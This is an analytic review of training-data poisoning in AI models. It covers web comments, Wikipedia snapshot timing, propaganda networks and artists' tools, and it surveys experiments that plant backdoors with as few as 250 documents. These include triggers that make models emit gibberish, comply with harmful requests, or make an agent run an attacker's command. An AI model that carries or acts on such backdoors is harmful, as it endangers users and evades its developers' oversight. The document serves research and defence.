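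Only some newer datasets include hashes. Gadre and colleagues released CommonPool with a hash for every image to guard against poisoning. Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC and MMC4-FF, all released after the first version of the team's paper, had no hashes. The NSA now recommends that curators publish hashes and that users check them when they download the data.

A hash check can detect only changes made to a file after the hash was computed. An image that was already malicious by then will pass. This matters for datasets that added their hashes late. Nobody had kept the original image files of LAION-400M, so its hashes have to come from a later download and can't be used to detect earlier changes.

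For Wikipedia, the team proposed making attackers keep a bad edit in place for longer, for example by copying the articles in random order over a full day. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia, so if an attacker edits an article at a random moment, there is roughly a 2.5 in 24 chance that the article is copied before a volunteer reverts the edit. About 90% of the attacked articles would be copied without the bad edit, as long as the attacker does not put it back.

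The other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a while before releasing it, and to apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The team estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be a day older, which hardly matters for training a model. The larger drawback is that someone has to review the edits, and small editions have few people to do it. Neither proposal would stop an edit that looks fine to a human reader.

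The researchers sent both proposals to Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. The NSA guidance of May 2025 still describes the snapshots as happening at known times, which suggests that Wikipedia had not adopted random ordering by then.

None of this helps much with an ordinary web crawl because, as the NSA guidance notes, a crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no curator who reviews changes. The guidance suggests accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites at once. This would also discard most material that appears in only one place. The guidance advises organisations that can't afford to check their data not to use web-crawled datasets until better safeguards exist.

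### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied a route that requires neither buying a domain nor guessing a schedule. Many pages let visitors post comments, and a crawler that copies the page usually copies the comments too. The researchers developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

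P(included) = P(page accepts the content) × P(text extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep the page)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage.

For the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of late 2025 and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in stored copies of those pages with short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the text extractor used for Dolma 3, which kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. They then applied the Dolma 3 filters in order. The last two columns show the share of pages that passed each step and the share of all scanned pages that remained after it.

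| Step | Passed this step | Left of all pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extractor keeps the planted text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep about 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Of the pages with their natural comments, 7.2% survived, and the researchers concluded that planting the text made no significant difference. The filters score whole documents, so whether a comment survives depends largely on the page around it. This may also explain why using a language model to rewrite planted comments repeatedly, with feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve their survival.

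The final figure is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. Graf and colleagues compare the result with experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. Getting 250 documents through would take roughly 190,000 attempts at 0.13% (250 / 0.0013), or about 167,000 at 0.15%.

The 190,000 are pages picked at random from the crawl, not comments, and about 97% of them have nowhere to comment. Without that first stage, the chance that a comment survives is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 posted comments would be enough.

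In other ways, the estimate overstates the attacker's chances. HALFLIFE treats every page with comments as open to new ones, but in the researchers' separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. If only pages like these were usable, and they survived filtering at the same rate, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03% and the attacker would need more than 800,000 random pages.

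Even pages with open forms may have defences that a stored copy does not show, such as spam filters or moderators who delete a comment before the next crawl. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming anyone, so nobody knows how many would have stayed up on real ones. They also tested only one set of filters, and a company's private crawler and pipeline could keep more or less of the poisoned text. Olmo 3's developers deleted long passages that recurred across documents, whereas HALFLIFE checked only for duplicates of whole documents. A 40-word comment may be too short for the removal of repeated passages to catch, but the experiment does not settle this.

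The comparison with 250 documents is also rough, because the poisoned documents in that experiment were about thirty times as long as a planted comment. Graf and colleagues found that comment-style text shifted the preferences of small models they trained, but they set the amount of poison themselves instead of planting it on the web.

### Why advertisements do not get through

Advertisements seem unlikely to carry poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to put them on thousands of other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because an automated auction fills them when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

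Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but all of it was either topic links Google had generated or stray program code, and none came from an advertiser.

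This result covers only advertisements placed by automated networks. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other material approved by a site's owner, which can appear in the page's ordinary text. Such material is harder to place at scale because the attacker has to deal with each publisher.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of content in pages that had passed all the filters. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

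| Planted content | Documents | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 310 | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | Claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed most of the triggers, because a fluent paraphrase tends to leave out meaningless strings. But the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, and about two thirds of the slanted claims remained, with their English improved. Rewriting web text therefore gives a developer some protection against backdoors that depend on odd strings, but little against propaganda. The test used one model and one instruction, and a model told to check claims might remove more of them.

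### Possible defences against planted comments

Graf and colleagues suggest several changes to curation pipelines but did not test them. The most direct is to recognise comments during text extraction and either drop them or filter them separately from the main text. Dropping all comments would close this route but would also remove any useful discussion they contain. Developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

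Website operators could reduce the risk by requiring accounts, limiting how fast visitors can post, or using moderation tools that catch repetitive comments. The WordPress publishing system is used on 85% of the pages with comments, so a safer default setting there would reach far more sites than persuading owners one at a time.

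## Has web training data been poisoned in practice?

People have published material meant to poison AI models, and at least one large model has learned some propaganda from the web almost word for word. It is much less clear whether planted web text has changed how any deployed model behaves. These claims need different evidence, which falls into four levels:

- Publication: someone has put out material meant to poison a model.
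- Collection: the material is in a crawl or a training set.
- Training: a developer has trained a model on it.
- Effect: the model behaves differently because of it.

Material can drop out at any level. A crawler may miss a page, filters may discard it, or a model may learn nothing noticeable from it. The table gives the highest level that public evidence supports in each case.

| Case | Material | Highest level |
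|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Faulty computer code for site owners to feed to crawlers | Publication |
| iocaine | Generated nonsense for site owners to feed to crawlers | Publication |
| Nightshade | Artists' images with barely visible changes | Publication |
| Pravda network | Pro-Kremlin news articles | Collection |
| Article by the Russian broadcaster RT | False claims about laboratories in Ukraine | Training, but probably not meant as poison |
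| Apertus | Harmless false facts and a trigger | Training, but the developers planted it themselves |

### Bad data for crawlers

Poison Fountain, a project that openly aims to damage AI, started in January 2026. Its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project supplies links to bad training data that website owners can hide in their pages for crawlers to follow. A project insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. That insider is the only source for both claims.

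About a week after the launch, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the material. Even a long list of participating sites would show only that those sites had published the material.

Other site owners mainly want crawlers to leave them alone. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that feeds generated nonsense to scrapers, whose traffic can overwhelm a website. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports that git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, keeps 14 processor cores permanently busy showing scrapers code changes that anyone could download with a single command. This uses more processor time than serving all legitimate visitors.

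The makers of iocaine hope to make scraping unprofitable. That could partly work even if AI developers throw away every page of nonsense, because they still have to pay to fetch and filter it.

### Nightshade

Researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool for artists, in January 2024. It changes an image's pixels in ways that people hardly notice but that make a model learn the image as something else. An image generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may draw the wrong thing when a user asks for a dog. This is clean-label poison, because the caption still fits the picture. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator.

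People downloaded the tool more than 250,000 times in five days, according to Artnet News. This shows strong demand, but not how many altered images artists posted or whether any company trained on them. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked how they might respond to the tool.

Developers may also be able to undo Nightshade's changes to images. *LightShed*, a method that academic researchers presented in 2025, detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy in their tests and could remove the alterations. Nightshade's creators want to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", as VentureBeat quotes them, so that paying artists for licences becomes a realistic alternative. Developers who detect the altered images and leave them out of training are therefore doing what the artists wanted, but Nightshade fails if they clean the images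 and train on them anyway.

### Protest and bystanders

Supporters of poisoning see it as a way for people with little power to resist companies that take their work without asking. Shawn Shan, the lead student author of the Nightshade paper, told Keegan (2023) that AI companies had far more power than artists. Thomson, who studies visual communication, suggests viewing poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. An article republished by Stuff (2026) compares it to civil disobedience and to older workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls.

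The main objection to deliberate poisoning is that it would harm people who use the models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". If Poison Fountain worked, the faulty code would reach programmers who use AI assistants, and then people who use those programmers' software. Nightshade is more narrowly aimed, since it affects only models trained on the altered images, but users of those models would still get the wrong pictures.

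The harm from poisoning may not fall mainly on the biggest companies. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points out that smaller developers and those who release open models are more likely to rely on public crawls and less likely to filter them rigorously. In *AI poisoning* (2026), Wilkowski accepts that poisoning can manipulate models, but finds it hard to describe this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

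### The Pravda network and live search

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated from the network's publishing rate that the sites put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

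The articles' low readership is one reason to suspect that they are meant for AI models, a practice the American Sunlight Project calls "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, members of the project referred only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. DFRLab considers the intent almost certain.

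In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers, debunked them in 48%, and were inconclusive in 18%.

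Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can repeat a page that was never in their training data. Some news reports missed this distinction. Meduza (2025), for example, reported that the network's articles had entered the training data.

Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a hoax in which a journalist published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page through search, because a day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model. A company can block a bad website from its chatbot's searches, but removing what a model has already learned may require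 expensive retraining.

The dates also make training an unlikely explanation for most of NewsGuard's results. In November 2024, four months before the audit came out, DFRLab found only 37 articles from the network's main English-language site in all of Common Crawl. The audited models could hardly have learned much from so few pages. But AI companies also run their own crawlers, and the count leaves out the network's sites in other languages.

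Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested a different explanation: data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search turns up mostly poor sources. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from two cities, asking each chatbot each question four times per city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

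The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims matching Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |

Data voids would produce this pattern, and they explain the citations well but the false answers less well. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, yet it never cited Pravda. Those answers could have come from other websites, from training data or from the model making things up. The pattern also doesn't rule out poisoned training data, which might also matter most on topics where the training data contains little else. Lawfare argues that data voids and deliberate grooming both occur.

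The 5% and 33% are not directly comparable, because the studies used different questions and counted answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for wording some of them to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. Their own study was small, and they call it preliminary. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. Four days after its audit, NewsGuard (2025) announced a service to protect AI companies from foreign disinformation. Even before the audit, though, its co-chief executive, Crovitz, had himself blamed data voids, in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

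### Traces in crawls and models

By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. Developers' filters may still remove them before training.

Brandizzi reports a much larger but less reliable count in *The Digital Poisoners*. He searched Common Crawl for 306 domains linked to the network and found nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone. He also found about 29,000 in Nemotron, a filtered training set from Nvidia. But he judged only 2.68% of the Common Crawl documents to be hardcore propaganda. About a third of the Common Crawl documents were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian, which suggests that the count included ordinary news outlets, such as the Slovak daily *Pravda* and the Ukrainian site *Ukrainska Pravda*. Their inclusion might also explain why the documents were more common in Nemotron's high-quality section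 than in its low-quality one.

DFRLab looked for propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that completes text and has not been tuned for conversation. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article to see whether it would produce the rest. They could not test much Pravda material this way, because most of it appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

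Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. A model is very unlikely to reproduce an article this closely by chance, so the article was almost certainly in Llama's training data. But RT publishes for human readers, and nothing suggests that it wrote this article to influence a model. The reproduction also doesn't show that the article changed Llama's answers to ordinary questions.

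DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any text from a website of Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab concludes that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee being in a model's training data. That is true, but the failed test is weak evidence that Llama was not trained on these pages, because a model can learn from a page without memorising it.

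The web design of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, seems to have limited how much of its text reached training data. Many of its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl does not run, so the copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same sites used ordinary HTML, and Llama could complete one almost word for word, but it may have learned that release from PR Newswire, a large distribution service that also published it.

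*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model from Switzerland, describes harmless poison that the developers planted in the training data for research. They added false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact, and 50 conversations, each included twice, meant to make the model reply in German whenever a particular string appears. This is a useful test case for other researchers, but the developers did not have to get the poison past a crawler or a filter. Finding out whether it had an effect would also require testing the finished model.

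### Why no one may have noticed a backdoor

No one appears to have publicly confirmed that a deployed model learned a backdoor that outsiders planted on the web. This is less reassuring if such a backdoor would be likely to go unnoticed.

Suppose someone thinks a model has a 20% chance of containing such a backdoor, and that public testing would expose it 90% of the time. If testing finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if testing would expose a backdoor only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 19%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to reality, because testers would have to guess the trigger from countless possible strings. An attacker who wants to use the backdoor later also has good reason not to reveal it.

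The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against attacks that would be easy to notice than against hidden ones. An activist who wanted publicity would probably reveal a successful backdoor. Poison that made a model worse at everything would show up in the developer's routine tests, although the developer might fix the problem without telling anyone.

Outsiders can search for poison in an open training set such as Dolma 3, but not in a closed one. Even in an open set, a text search helps only if they already know what to look for.

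## How much corruption does it take to change a model?

How much corruption a model can tolerate depends heavily on whether the corrupted examples are consistent with each other. An image classifier can learn from labels that are mostly wrong if the errors are random, but 250 documents in 260 billion tokens of text can create a backdoor in a language model if they all train it toward the same behavior.

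### Why random errors do little harm

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained classifiers on corrupted versions of three standard image collections. For MNIST's handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one, and the classifier still got more than 90% of the test images right.

This is possible because random errors are spread across many labels, so no single wrong label becomes the most common. Suppose an image of a 3 has one clean label and 100 random labels, spread evenly across the ten digits. Then "3" gets 11 labels and every other digit gets ten. About 89% of the labels are wrong, but the right one is still the most common.

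The same reasoning gives a general limit for uniform noise. With K classes and a noise rate of δ, the correct label remains the most common one for each class as long as 1 − δ > δ/(K − 1), or δ < (K − 1)/K. The limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows. The proof doesn't establish how much data this takes, and Rolnick and colleagues found that noisier labels require considerably more.

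Rolnick's classifiers also tolerated label errors that favoured easily confused classes. But more data stops helping once a wrong label becomes the most common one, as happened with the shrews in CIFAR-100N.

Backdoor examples all link the same trigger to the same target output, so their effects do not cancel out. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken that link. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis attacked models built like CLIP, trained on datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned images from the web. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary images. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), such attacks reach a high success rate when 0.01% of the training data is poisoned, much less than attacks on ordinary classifiers need. That is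 300 pairs in a dataset of 3 million.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested whether larger language models need more poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that much text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and ran every combination three times.

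The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure its effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of 50 meant the output was noticeably worse. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

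The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. The backdoor began to work in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and in the 600-million-parameter models after about 150 to 250. The larger models therefore needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, and possibly fewer.

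Souly and colleagues call the required number of poisoned documents "near-constant", which is fair but imprecise. They showed that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, so it could vary by a factor of up to 2.5. The amount of training text varied by a factor of 43 across the same experiments.

They then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved during training. The researchers resumed training from the copy saved halfway through and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples in the new data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many the model had been trained on.

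A model processes training examples in batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because a model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Poisoned examples from the web would usually be spread too thinly for this to matter.

The amount of prior clean training made little difference. Copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost the end all learned the backdoor after four batches of only poisoned examples. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100, so 250 is not a universal threshold. Concentrating the poison in a few batches and using a low learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller, probably both raised the number.

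The pattern also held for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to give Meta's Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The researchers fitted an equation to these results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

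attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this equation, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the β needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same results. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another fine-tuning backdoor, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

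### Count or rate?

Other pretraining studies report the dose as a rate, but the results of one by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with the fixed count that Souly and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and found that a gibberish backdoor clearly worked at poison rates of 0.001% and above. All their models read 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% meant 1 million poisoned tokens, and the next lower rate they tried, 0.0001%, meant 100,000. The threshold that Souly and colleagues found, between 100 and 250 documents, is about 168,000 to 420,000 tokens, which falls within that range. Of the two studies, only Souly's varied the amount of clean text in a way that could separate the effect of count from that of rate.

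Graf and colleagues also set the amount of poison as a rate. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the chosen company. At a poison rate of 0.001%, that frequency rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

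The models read about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest had also read 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The differences between models mostly disappear when the results are arranged by the number of poisoned tokens:

| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
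| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 |

Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that count matters for slanted opinions as well as for backdoors, although the experiment was not designed to compare count with rate. The effect may also have a limit, since the shift in opinions hardly grows beyond a few million poisoned tokens.

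In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same at that size, 250 would be enough.

### Poison that never shows the behaviour

In most of these experiments, the poisoned text contains the behaviour the attacker wants. Tan and colleagues used only the reply "Sure" in their poisoned examples, but some of their models still gave harmful answers after the trigger. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt that never appeared in the training data. They used an optimisation method to find texts that would move the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would. These texts made up less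 than 0.005% of the training tokens, which is at most 500,000 tokens for their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters.

The method is meant to let owners of a dataset prove that someone trained a model on it. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something from the poison, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. The test can count a secret token as a match if it is anywhere among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, even five matches out of 20 would happen by chance less than once in a trillion tries.

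Souly and colleagues see indirect poisoning as a challenge for defenders who rely on filtering. However, the texts in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiment would have been easy to filter out, because they read as jumbled words and a standard quality classifier rejected all of them. Bouaziz and colleagues also did not test whether the effect survives the later stages of training.

### What later training removes

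A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Before releasing it as a chatbot, developers post-train it on example conversations and people's preferences between answers. Attackers on the web can usually reach only the pretraining data, so the harm to users depends on how much of the poison's effect remains after post-training.

Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours at a poison rate of 0.1% and then post-trained the models on clean data. Three of the four persisted:

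- After a trigger, the models produced gibberish, in up to 100% of answers.
- After a trigger, they repeated their prompt, which could expose confidential instructions.
- With no trigger, they favoured certain products and false factual claims.

The fourth backdoor, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not persist. A safety classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn this behaviour. In earlier work on "sleeper agents", safety training failed to remove backdoors, but they point out that those backdoors were planted by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

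Slanted opinions faded much more in Graf's experiment. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 19.0 points to 2.6 after fine-tuning on clean conversations. At 0.001%, it fell from 11.2 to 2.3, so a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to the final shift. When the planted comments had no labels marking the question and the answer, the final shift was −0.3 points. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the small remaining shifts could be noise.

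This conflicts less with the result from Zhang and colleagues than it appears to, because they called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training. A lasting shift of two or three points could meet that standard.

Souly and colleagues tested how well their language-switching backdoor lasted, but did not put their gibberish backdoor through post-training. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly. They also fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test was unusually favourable to the defender because the new examples taught almost the exact opposite of the backdoor, whereas a real developer would not know which behaviour to train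 against.

Enough ordinary clean data can also remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, then training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

Post-training may remove the behaviours it contradicts, which could partly explain these results. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which contradicts a backdoor that makes it comply, but it doesn't cover how to respond to a meaningless trigger that calls for gibberish. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Graf's fine-tuning on general chat and safety data still removed most of the preference for one company over another.

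### A backdoor that takes action

An AI agent that can run commands on a computer could do much more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make such an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data: example conversations, preferences between answers, and automatically scored practice on command-line tasks.

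The success rate depended heavily on the trigger. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, it was 92.7% when the trigger was a kind of text that could appear naturally in a user's request, and 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

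These success rates are higher than the chance that a single request would set off the attack, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. If the chance on each try were p for every prompt, the reported rate would be 1 − (1 − p)³². A rate of 92.7% would then require a p of only about 8%, and a rate of 10.5% would require about 0.35%. Prompts differ, so the average chance per try is higher than these estimates. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is a realistic measure because an agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

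The form of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. The results above come from documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Poison written as example conversations, the form that Zhang and colleagues used, had a success rate of only 3.2% with the ordinary-text trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. Because success depends on the form of the poison as well as the amount, a failed attack does not prove that there was too little poison.

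The 0.1% dose was also far larger than 250 documents, at 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents. Graf estimates that 0.13% of randomly chosen web pages would carry a planted comment into a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to get 500,000 into the set.

Hu and colleagues tested smaller doses only on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, and trained one model at each rate:

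| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% |

The lowest dose is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in Souly's models, but here the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. This suggests that a more complex behaviour needs more poison, although the agents had also been through post-training and Souly's models had not. The results for the two lower doses are uncertain because the attack succeeded on so few of the roughly 1,000 test prompts: about 14 at the lowest dose and eight at the next lowest. Nobody has reported how the more dangerous ordinary-text trigger performs at these doses.

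Souly and colleagues state that they had not assessed whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and their simulated post-training nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia. Their paper therefore does not support Hu and colleagues' claim that the backdoors survived post-training.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

The studies seem to give different answers, partly because they changed different things as the models grew:

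| Study | Clean text for larger models | Poison for larger models | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Same | Larger models repeated their prompts more readily; no clear pattern for the other attacks |
| Souly and colleagues | More | Same | Little difference |
| Graf and colleagues | More | More | Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models |
| Hu and colleagues | Same | Same | Larger models were much more vulnerable |

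In Hu's experiment, success with the ordinary-text trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that larger models learned the secrets more strongly, but they trained the largest model on twice as much text as the others.

The evidence on models before post-training is fairly consistent. A larger model seems to learn from a given amount of poison at least as easily as a smaller one, even when it is trained on much more clean text. Larger models are in one sense more exposed, because an attacker can succeed by poisoning a smaller share of the data. A larger training set also contains more pages that an attacker could have reached.

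Evidence conflicts on whether larger models keep more of the poison's effect after post-training. In Graf's experiment, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest less than 15%, even though the largest was trained on 20 times as much poison. Hu and colleagues found the reverse, and suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen connection. The results may differ because the experiments tested different behaviours. Clean conversations may change how a model compares two companies, but they are unlikely to include the command in Hu's backdoor. That backdoor hardly worked until post-training had taught the models the format in which agents receive requests. No experiment has tested both behaviours on the same models, so this explanation remains a guess.

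### What no one has tested at frontier scale

These pretraining experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, trained on at most about 300 billion tokens of text. The most capable commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable as their own 4-billion-parameter model, but say that confirming this would take much more computing power than they had. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the fixed count will hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

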